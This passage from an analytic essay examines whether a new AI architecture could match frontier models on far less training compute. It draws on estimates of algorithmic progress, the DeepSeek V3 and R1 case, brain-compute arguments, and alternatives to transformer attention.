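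The group extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360×. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352×, and a better division of compute between parameters and training text contributed another 3.7×. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed that model and data should grow at the same rate, and following the earlier advice wastes more compute as scale increases. Because gains multiply, the group compared their logarithms, and by that measure the move to transformers and the better division of compute account for 88 per cent of the total. The remaining 2.6× came from changes whose gains the group treated as constant, including a 2× estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which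 use only some of their parameters for each token.

The 2022 correction changed the slope without a new architecture or any deep new idea, so Kuhn would hardly have called it a revolution. It still counts as a small break under the measurable definition, and it favoured developers with large budgets.

There are good reasons to distrust the 3,360× figure. The final experiments took three days on eight older graphics processors, and the largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the figure relies on extrapolating across a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTM's exponent may also be too low, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs.

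The estimated gain also depends on which model's budget is fixed. If the transformer has 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 3,360× as much compute to match it. If the LSTM has that budget instead, as in the definition of f(C) above, the gain is roughly 600×. The two figures would be identical if the gain were the same at every budget.

Whether efficiency appears to improve at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to the same recipe. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. The 2× figure may be too low, since Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP, both growing with compute.

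None of this changes the direction of the result. The best-measured change of architecture in language models helped large developers most, which is bad news for anyone hoping that the next one will favour small developers. At 10^16 FLOP, the group estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, would give in the same time.

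But this is one case, and it may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. For fifteen years the best-funded researchers have had more compute every year and have kept the methods that could use it, so their record is weaker evidence about methods that nobody had much reason to look for.

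### The trend a break has to beat

A large efficiency gain does not by itself show a conceptual break, because ordinary progress already delivers large gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a fall of nearly 3× a year. Some other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× based on falling prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a halving time of 9 months for image recognition.

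*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a higher figure. It models a system's capability as k·log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the system's methods. It estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one recipe and several sizes, then measures how fast b rose among the best models. The central estimate is 6× a year, with a range from 1 to 50×. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. If extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress, so the Llama 3.1 family, which has a low k, gives 20× a year, while Llama 2 gives 4×.

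The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of a series of scores on a benchmark index fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. The author's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

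Much of the difference arises because MIRI measured catching up with a result that someone has already achieved. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can train on the leader's outputs. MIRI includes distilled models without counting their teachers' compute, which is reasonable because later developers will have earlier models to learn from. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because they wanted to know what a given amount of compute achieves by itself. The 2024 estimate covers only the first stage of training, on ordinary text, so it misses the later training that produced reasoning models. MIRI includes that later training, and tests reasoning models at their highest effort without counting the extra inference compute.

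Some of the difference is noise. For one score, MIRI's method estimates that the compute needed fell 30,000× a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. MIRI acknowledges that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. A critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the result. With both removed, the average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The choice of score also affects the estimate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because old ones can reach it with a little more compute. Old methods may be unable to reach a very hard target however much compute they use.

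Architecture is only part of what these rates measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's public recipe on each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text gave a gain of 12.0× over the period and better recipes 3.7×. Together they gave only 1.57× a year. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale, and that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. Even so, better data should be the default explanation for an announced tenfold gain.

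If the compute needed for a fixed result falls 3× a year, a hundredfold reduction takes a little over four years. At 6× it takes two and a half years, at 16× about 20 months, and at 60× about 14 months. A small model that matches the best model of two years earlier is therefore roughly in line with the trend. The event defined at the start is much more demanding, because three points on the index are only about eleven weeks of progress. Even at 60× a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 2.4 in that time. The new architecture would have to supply most of the remaining factor of about 40.

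In the model behind the 6× estimate, with k at its average of 0.168, a hundredfold difference in compute is worth about 0.77 units of capability, and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. A developer with a hundredth of another's compute is therefore about 17 months behind if both use the same methods. For that lag to shrink to eleven weeks after everyone had adopted the new architecture, the return to compute would have to fall by a factor of roughly six or seven. In the worked example of a shrinking gain, the exponent fell by a factor of only 1.5. A constant gain could produce the event only while the small developer had the method and the large ones did not.

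### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. R1 performed almost as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had come out months earlier. Some commentators concluded that frontier AI no longer needed enormous computers.

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, V3 took at most a tenth as much compute to train. Epoch puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 version that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so V3 took no more than that. The low cost that made V3 famous is a poorer guide than the FLOP count, because it covered only the final training run.

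At 3× a year, a tenfold fall takes about two years. At 16× it takes ten months, and at 60× about seven. V3's five months is faster than all of these, but it is weak evidence of a break from the trend. Estimates of the trend differ by a factor of twenty, and V3's result depends heavily on an unusually favourable comparison with Llama 3.1-405B. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached a similar level before Llama did, and neither company has published its training compute. If either model used much less than Llama, V3's improvement on the most efficient earlier model was smaller and took longer.

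V3's design also gives little reason to suspect a break. It is a mixture-of-experts transformer with a modified form of attention that compresses stored keys and values, mainly to save memory when the model is in use. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts this attention method among the bigger architectural changes that large laboratories had recently adopted. But Epoch AI notes that V3 does not look very different from GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. And if the studies that Forethought cites are right, the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, so developers with more chips could gain more efficiency from them than V3 did. Six months after R1, xAI released Grok 4, which had used about 130 times the training compute of V3.2-Exp.

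R1 is a more interesting case because it was part of a real change in method. Reasoning models learn to work through many steps before they reply, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI estimates that this improved early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a roughly 10× increase in training compute would have. But OpenAI made the change first, and R1 showed how quickly a competitor could copy it. Epoch AI finds that speed less surprising if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. Reasoning also uses more compute for each answer, so it replaces some of the dependence on training compute with dependence on inference compute.

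V3 was therefore most likely part of a steep trend in efficiency, and R1 a quick copy of another developer's advance. Neither let its users keep up with the frontier on a hundredth of the compute.

### Signs of a real break

The most direct sign would be a different slope in matched training runs. Researchers would train the new architecture and a well-tuned transformer on the same data, at five or more compute budgets from 10^19 to 10^23 FLOP. A hundred H100s could complete a run at the largest budget in about a month. The gain at the top of the range should be at least a factor of 100, measured in actual runs rather than extrapolated, and no larger than at the bottom. If the gain grows with the budget, the break is real but favours large owners. A poorly tuned transformer could produce a false result. For example, researchers long believed that a simple training algorithm was far worse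 for transformers than the standard one, until better settings closed most of the gap. The test could also miss a gain that becomes large only above 10^23 FLOP.

Anyone without access to the training runs could look for frontier performance from a small budget, using the threshold in the event defined at the start. The most likely cause of a false alarm is an undisclosed teacher model, followed by training aimed at the benchmarks and very long computation on each answer. Testers can reduce the last two risks by using questions written after training ended and setting the same limit on inference compute for every model. Reproduction by a second organisation helps with the first risk only if that organisation did not train its model on the same teacher's outputs.

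A break might also appear as *faster progress at fixed compute*. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier, where compute also grows. If the best score among models trained with less than, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP rose as fast as the frontier for more than a year, extra compute would seem to add very little. But better distillation or a slowdown at the frontier could produce the same pattern.

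Noise in the data can also look like a change of pace. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations on simulated scores. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. On real data, it found that frontier progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of the threshold of 2 and some months before the first reasoning models. Even the arrival of reasoning models, the biggest recent change of method, does not stand out clearly in the index.

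Large developers' spending may be harder to misread than any single benchmark result. If a new method had weakened the return to scale, they would have less reason to build bigger training runs. A suitable threshold would be two years without growth in the largest known run, when the trend predicts a 25-fold increase, while the frontier score kept rising at its usual rate. Secrecy, a shortage of electricity or a shift of computing from training to use could also produce this pattern, and GPT-5 was already better than its predecessor despite taking less training compute. Continued growth in spending would not rule out a break. After a constant or growing gain, each chip would do more useful work, so the richest companies would probably want to buy even more of them.

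## What the human brain shows about how little computing intelligence needs

The history of language models gives little reason to expect a method that matches the frontier on a hundredth of the compute. The main evidence that such a method could exist is the human brain, which learns to speak, reason and do science with very modest resources. The argument has four premises:

1. The brain is generally intelligent, and it runs on 10 to 20 watts.
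2. Its work is equivalent to about 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100.
3. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP on the way to adult expertise. Training Grok 4 took some 500 times as much.
4. Researchers can find the brain's learning method and run it on digital chips.

If all four are true, a developer could train an AI with human-level ability on about 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do that in a month. This amount of compute is a fifth of the training limit in the event defined at the start.

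Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second depends on an uncertain conversion, the third leaves out evolution, and the fourth assumes a discovery that nobody has made.

### Converting neurons into FLOP

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Neurons communicate by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) by the spikes per second at each (0.1 to 1) and the FLOP assumed necessary to reproduce each spike's effect (1 to 100), which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more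 than 10^21 below 10 per cent.

Across this range, thirty years of brain activity comes to anywhere from 10^22 FLOP, at 10^13 FLOP a second, to 10^26 FLOP, at 10^17. The higher total is a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. The argument supports a hundredfold saving only if the brain's rate is below about 5 × 10^15 FLOP a second. Carlsmith's central figure is below that limit by a factor of five, a thin margin for an estimate this rough.

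Some much higher estimates are based on the brain's energy use. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives the most bits it could erase per second. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says he expects this method to substantially overestimate how much computing the brain does. A neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he thinks this takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum.

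Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he defends estimates of 10^14 synapses and about 1 FLOP per spike. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least the broad competence of a person.) He also argues that running the brain's algorithm should take far less work than simulating its neurons. For comparison, one programmer struggled to make an exact imitation of a 1990s games console, which ran at about 3 megahertz, run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. Less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

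Byrnes concludes that 10^14 FLOP a second is a very conservative upper bound on the computing needed for human-level intelligence. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics processor for video games, performs about 8 × 10^13. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer of early 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient. The 108 people who answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17, which is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. He suggests that they may have been thinking of a huge language model that could pass the site's less demanding test.

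The console comparison is a good reason to think that estimates based on simulating neurons overstate how much computing intelligence needs. But programmers knew what the console was supposed to compute, so they could tell which details to leave out. Nobody knows what the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is supposed to compute, and Byrnes admits he gives no justification for his guess that intelligence might need 100 times less computing than simulating neurons.

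The brain also doesn't necessarily use the least possible computing for a task. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any person, while a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses. Estimates of the brain's computing are therefore best read as amounts that would be enough with the right software. The minimum could be much lower, at least for abilities that evolution never favoured.

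### Memory and the movement of data

A FLOP count covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, but he warns that memory and data transfer are often the real constraints. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic data, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step.

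In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, estimates that a single graphics processor from 2021 could do the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. He proposes using about 1,000 processors, which together could run about 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at once. Each copy would be cheap, but running even one would require the whole cluster. Newer chips would still require a cluster of similar size. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

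A reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adds that a graphics processor reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while brain activity is sparse. An H100 must reuse each number many times to run at full speed, but a typical synapse passes a signal at most once a second.

Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less information than its synapse count suggests. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read a hundred times a second. He thinks most memories are inactive at any moment anyway, since people often need a hint before they remember something.

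Byrnes later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after considering people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 books almost word for word. That much would fit on two H100s but not on an RTX 4090. More importantly, he corrected his mistake of equating the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to track possibilities that mostly turn out to be wrong, and developers can compress the result only after training.

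This makes training on one gaming computer look unlikely, even if such a computer could run the finished system. It weakens the wider argument much less, because a mid-sized company can rent 1,000 chips.

### Whether the brain is close to physical limits

Cannell's main claim is that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 0.02 electronvolts, but he argues that the practical limits are higher because a reliable switch needs up to 1 electronvolt and signals lose energy all along the wires that carry them. He estimates that a graphics processor uses some 30 times as much energy as the brain for similar computing. If he is right, an AI that reached human level on ordinary chips could not become a million times more efficient by rewriting its own software, as some accounts of sudden superintelligence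 suppose.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, and a machine can in principle recover part of the energy it uses to represent one. Cannell's method gives about 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit multiplication, while thermodynamics requires less than 0.32. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat. His claim is therefore about what engineers can build in the foreseeable future, and future hardware could overturn it. A comment under *Brain Efficiency* adds that a brain can be highly efficient by one measure and very inefficient by another. For example, a data centre can use far more power than a skull could shed as heat.

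The dispute over energy has little bearing on how much compute training needs. Cannell, the leading defender of the brain's efficiency, accepts that human-level training could be cheap. He thinks that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train about 1,000 brain-sized agents on as many processors in roughly a month for about $1 million. At his figure of 1 kilowatt per agent, the cluster would draw about 1 megawatt, roughly a thousandth of what the largest data centres use. He disputes that AI could then go far beyond the brain on the same hardware.

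Cannell's argument about learning is a more serious challenge to anyone who expects a very different method. He thinks deep learning has already rediscovered much of what the brain does. For example, networks trained on natural images develop features like those in the visual cortex. Games fit his case less well, because the brain seems to learn far more from each game than the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Cannell says AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as he thinks a professional plays in ten years, but he miscalculated. The training he describes, 100,000 updates on 4,000 positions each, comes to about 4 million games at 100 positions a game. AlphaZero also examined at least ten times as many imagined positions for each move.

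The gap in language is larger still. Cannell estimates that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, while Llama 3.1-405B trained on more than a thousand times as many tokens. He attributes some of this to the training material. People learn what words refer to by seeing and acting, and they choose what to read, whereas a language model gets an enormous, repetitive sample of the internet. If better-chosen material could close most of the gap, doing so would not require a new architecture.

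### Evolution as unpaid training

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and the figure of 10^24 FLOP doesn't include that search through different designs. If developers had to repeat the search, it could easily take more computation than every training run so far.

But the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on much knowledge directly. It has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1-405B's parameter file. It must also describe the rest of the body, so most of what adults know must come from their own learning. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's wiring and learning settings, but he thinks a small team could reproduce the important parts by trial and error. He also points out that human brains changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and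 that people with the same brain design went on to build computers and rockets, which natural selection could not have prepared them for.

A short recipe can take a very long time to find, just as a short password can take years to guess. The small difference between humans and chimpanzees shows only that the last step was short, since nearly all of evolution's search came before it. But unlike evolution, researchers can reason about designs, test them in hours instead of generations, and study a finished brain.

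Once the search for a learning method had succeeded, the amount of computing it took would matter much less. Every later developer can use the method, and unlike a teacher model, it does not need replacing for each new level of ability. Evolution is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a discovery is near than to the claim that training would need little computing afterwards.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden break

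In 2025 Byrnes set out a fuller and more alarming version of the argument. He expects that language models will never be able to, for example, found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. Many AI researchers disagree, and some forecasts have language models reaching general intelligence within a few years. Byrnes thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

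Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells. In his view, it starts out largely untrained and learns vision, language and planning with much the same circuitry. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on them have produced only toy results. Byrnes infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Since transformers and LSTMs already have different scaling curves, he sees no reason why a method that differs more from both should follow either curve.

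He guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. If the baseline is GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or one 25,000th of Grok 4's training compute. He thinks one gaming processor might be enough for training, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40 per cent of peak speed, ten H100s would need about two months, so his figures are only roughly consistent. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the training.

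Training such an AI would also require similar equipment to running one. Byrnes observed in 2023 that a person takes about 20 years of brain activity to become a competent engineer, so training takes only about 20 times as much computing as a year of work. One extrapolation from language models gives a ratio of several hundred million. If the lower ratio held for machines, almost anyone who could run the AI could also train one.

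Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first useful version to superhuman ability would take very little research. He estimates between zero and 30 person-years, while *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models, assumes millions. The estimates differ because the systems learn differently. A language model gets close to human performance quickly by imitating human text, but then has less to imitate. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from experience, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language with its own grammar.

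Byrnes argues that by the time such a system could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would already have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and let the copies share what they learned. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took very little work to take far beyond the level of a skilled player after a lot of work to get it there. He estimates that the system would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less.

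He also expects outsiders to notice late, because language models already do so much that a rival method would attract little money or attention until it could do something they could not. Until then it would look like many other niche research fields, with small demonstrations and perhaps a few uses in robotics. Its training runs would be too small for a regulator to find by watching large data centres, and the system might reach superhuman ability during testing, before its developers had released anything.

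### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a method this good could remain undiscovered even though it would be worth an enormous amount of money. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are large, but his counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize and whose proof might turn out to be short.

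The nuclear chain reaction is a better comparison than the suitcase, because no industry was spending billions of dollars on better luggage. Nobody could have built a reactor before physicists understood fission, but once they did, it took only about four years. Something similar could happen in AI if a piece of theory is missing. The comparison doesn't help estimate when that theory will arrive, though, and neuroscientists have been looking for it for decades.

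The search for better methods has also been less thorough than the size of the AI industry suggests, because the largest budgets have gone to one family of methods and the computers that run it. Researchers' failure so far to find a better method should lower estimates of the chance of a discovery in a given year, but it is far from ruling one out.

### Whether it would arrive gradually

Early versions of a technology are usually poor, so the first brain-like systems would probably learn slowly, waste computing and fail at many tasks. They might therefore appear on large clusters years before versions for small computers, which would give outsiders time to notice.

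Animals make this objection stronger. A mouse has a much smaller cortex than a human but of the same general kind, and it can find its way around, remember places and learn from a few bad experiences. A machine with equivalent abilities would be valuable in robotics long before anyone built a human-level one. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that "very cheap AIs at the level of crows" could do a significant part of human intellectual work. If so, partial success should be profitable and visible.

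Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some obstacle took years to remove and, in the meantime, left the system good enough to impress people but not superhuman. He cannot think of such an obstacle. He adds that once researchers understood the brain's general method, they could look up the remaining details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

He can't name the obstacle, which is unsurprising because nobody has seen the algorithm. Language models turned out to have an obstacle of this kind. They could answer difficult exam questions well before they could reliably complete long tasks.

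Byrnes's reply works better for technologies with a threshold. A nuclear pile just below the critical point produces almost no useful power, and an aeroplane with 80 per cent of the lift it needs stays on the ground. The wide range of abilities among animals suggests that intelligence has no threshold as sharp as these, but its economic effects might have one. If people have to check everything a system does, it saves them little work until it is reliable enough to leave alone, and then it can replace them quite suddenly.

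A gradual arrival seems more likely, and it would favour the largest companies, which would have time to notice the method, hire people who understood it and apply far more compute. A small group could stay ahead for long only if progress were nearly as fast as Byrnes expects.

### Combining brain-like methods with language models

Developers may be able to combine the two approaches. On one view, the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same job, since both build a large model of the world by learning to predict. Language models would then lack only what other parts of the brain do, such as setting goals, deciding what to remember and learning continuously from experience. Developers could add these functions to an existing model instead of starting again.

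Byrnes would object that imitation is the wrong foundation. A person who hears something confusing usually notices and asks about it, while a model trained to imitate text learns to produce whatever usually comes next. The objection is weaker for reasoning models, which also learn by trial and error. A combination is probably the easier path, because it would be useful from the start and improve on a product companies already sell.

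It would also do much less to end the dependence on training compute. A developer who cheaply added a new kind of memory to a large model would still depend on whoever trained that model, as with distillation. That would change only if the added learning method became good enough to make the original training unnecessary.

### From possibility to forecast

The human brain makes it quite likely that human-level learning is possible on something like 10^24 FLOP, but it doesn't show when people will discover how to do it. Birds similarly showed for thousands of years that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have used them to predict that it would take people until 1903. In 2025, Byrnes guessed with low confidence that the discovery would take 5 to 25 years, and he was sceptical of anything sooner. Less than two years of that range fall before the end of 2031, so even Byrnes,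 who expects the break to be sudden, gives little reason to expect it by then.

The brain also provides no evidence about who would find the method or use it first. A university group with ten chips could discover it, or a large company could find it by studying the weaknesses of its own models.

The event requires more than human-level ability, because the model must match the best models of its day. No single person knows as much as a frontier language model, and most people would do badly on many of the specialist questions used to test one. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would still have to study an enormous range of subjects, which would add to its training compute.

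The human brain is a single point on the curve relating compute to capability. It may show what 10^24 FLOP can achieve, but not how much an AI would gain from 500 times more. Comparing species helps little, because their bodies, senses and lives differ too much. Long-finned pilot whales, for example, have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex and humans about 20 billion, according to Cannell. If brain-like learning kept improving with compute, the companies with the largest data centres would still have the best AI.

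Byrnes answers that absolute ability can matter more than rank. An AI as capable as a great scientist could help a small group do important research, or make a dangerous virus, even if a large company had a better AI. On that view, the method could give people without large data centres access to human-level ability, while the owners of those data centres kept the most capable systems.

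## What the proposed successors to the transformer have shown

Researchers have built many models that depart from the standard transformer, some inspired by the brain. As of November 2026, no published result shows any of them matching a frontier model with equal or less training compute. Several designs need much less compute to process long texts, and the leading open-weight models already use them in part. The claims about training with less compute are bolder, but they rest on small experiments in which the training data and method accounted for much of the result.

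### Why attention gets expensive on long texts

Because attention scores tokens in pairs, a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 scores, and doubling its length quadruples the work. The model's other work, which is mostly multiplying each token's vector by the parameters, only doubles. The total number of FLOP needed to read a text is roughly

2·N·n + 2·d·L·n²

N is the number of parameters, d the length of each token's vector and L the number of layers. The second term is the compute used by attention. In each layer, every pair of tokens takes about 2·d FLOP to compute the score and another 2·d to add the weighted value.

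Llama 3.1-405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. When it reads 1,000 tokens, attention adds about 0.5 per cent to the rest of the computation, and at 8,000 tokens it adds 4 per cent. Attention takes as much computation as everything else at about 200,000 tokens, and five times as much at a million. Models that use fewer parameters per token reach the point of equality with fewer tokens.

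Meta did most of Llama's training on passages of about 8,000 tokens, so even attention that needed no computation would have saved only a few per cent of the training compute. More efficient attention mainly helps people who run models on long documents, large programming projects or long chains of reasoning. It also saves memory. Llama stores about half a megabyte of keys and values for each token it has processed, so a million tokens would fill the memory of more than six H100s.

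### Running summaries in place of attention

Linear attention removes the growing store of keys and values. Ordinary attention applies an exponential function to each score before using it as a weight. Without that function, the output for token t is the sum of (q_t·k_i)·v_i over all tokens i up to t, where q, k and v are the query, key and value. The same sum can be written as S_t·q_t, where S is a table of numbers that the model updates once per token:

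S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ

The last term multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so each new token takes as much computation as the one before.

This design limits the model's memory. Models divide attention into parallel parts called heads, often with keys of 128 numbers. A query can recover a value cleanly only if that value's key is perpendicular to all the others, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular directions. In longer texts, the stored values start to interfere with one another.

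State-space models use a similar formula, derived from the mathematics of physical systems that change over time. Mamba-2, one of the best known, multiplies the old table by a number a_t between 0 and 1 before adding the new token. If a_t is 0.99 for 500 tokens in a row, less than one per cent of the earlier information remains. The model computes a_t from the current token, so it can learn to keep its memory through irrelevant text and clear it when the subject changes. Mamba-2 can also process training text in large blocks, because its updates combine by simple multiplication and addition. It therefore suits graphics chips much better than an LSTM.

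Models that rely entirely on such summaries have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts the main examples, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, at under 15 billion parameters. The Mamba and Hyena language models trained on passages of at most about 2,000 tokens, where the saving is smallest. The evidence that these two designs can handle long texts comes only from artificial tasks.

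### Sparse attention

Sparse attention, unlike linear attention, keeps the key and value of every token. The simplest version reads only a fixed window of recent tokens, which takes little compute but misses anything important further back. DeepSeek's version uses a small extra network, called an indexer, to score all the earlier tokens and pick the 2,048 most relevant.

Each of the indexer's scores takes little computation, but the indexer must compute one for every pair of tokens. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer takes more computation than the attention it serves once a text passes about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million. They work for Subquadratic, a start-up that sells a competing method. To reduce the indexer's computation, GLM-5.3 and LongCat-2.0 reuse one layer's selection of tokens in later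 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

Some theoretical evidence also suggests that these shortcuts reduce what a model can do. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a single layer of sparse attention is weaker than full attention at finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It also finds that even exponentially more linear layers do little to make up for missing full-attention layers. Such proofs concern specially constructed tasks, so they don't show how much worse a model would do on ordinary text.

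### Hybrids

Most developers who adopt these methods combine them with ordinary attention in hybrid models. Tan and colleagues classified 58 language model releases by their published designs. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. The sample is hand-picked, and the hybrid category includes models that only mix full attention with fixed windows.

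The survey also covers eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models in September 2026. Five of them use linear layers, which keep a running summary of the text, for most of their layers. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses three linear layers for every full-attention layer, which can look back over the whole text. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, has the same ratio. K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer. All eleven models have some way to look up individual earlier tokens.

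*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests why a few attention layers can be enough. In the hybrids it examined, the linear layers helped construct the query that the attention layers then used to find the right token. The linear layers therefore do more than store a rough summary of the text.

A hybrid reduces computation by a limited amount. If three-quarters of Llama's attention layers required no computation, the total work of reading 8,000 tokens would fall by 3 per cent, and that of reading a million by about 63 per cent. The reduction could not exceed a factor of four for a text of any length, because the work done by the remaining attention layers would still grow with the square of the length.

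MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built its M1 model as a hybrid that used mostly linear attention, but returned to full attention in M2. Ramirez and colleagues recount that MiniMax's experimental hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did clearly worse at larger scale on problems that require several connected steps. The supporting software was also less mature, a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery. By June 2026 MiniMax had changed direction again with M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Its experience is a reason to be careful with designs tested only on small models and standard benchmarks.

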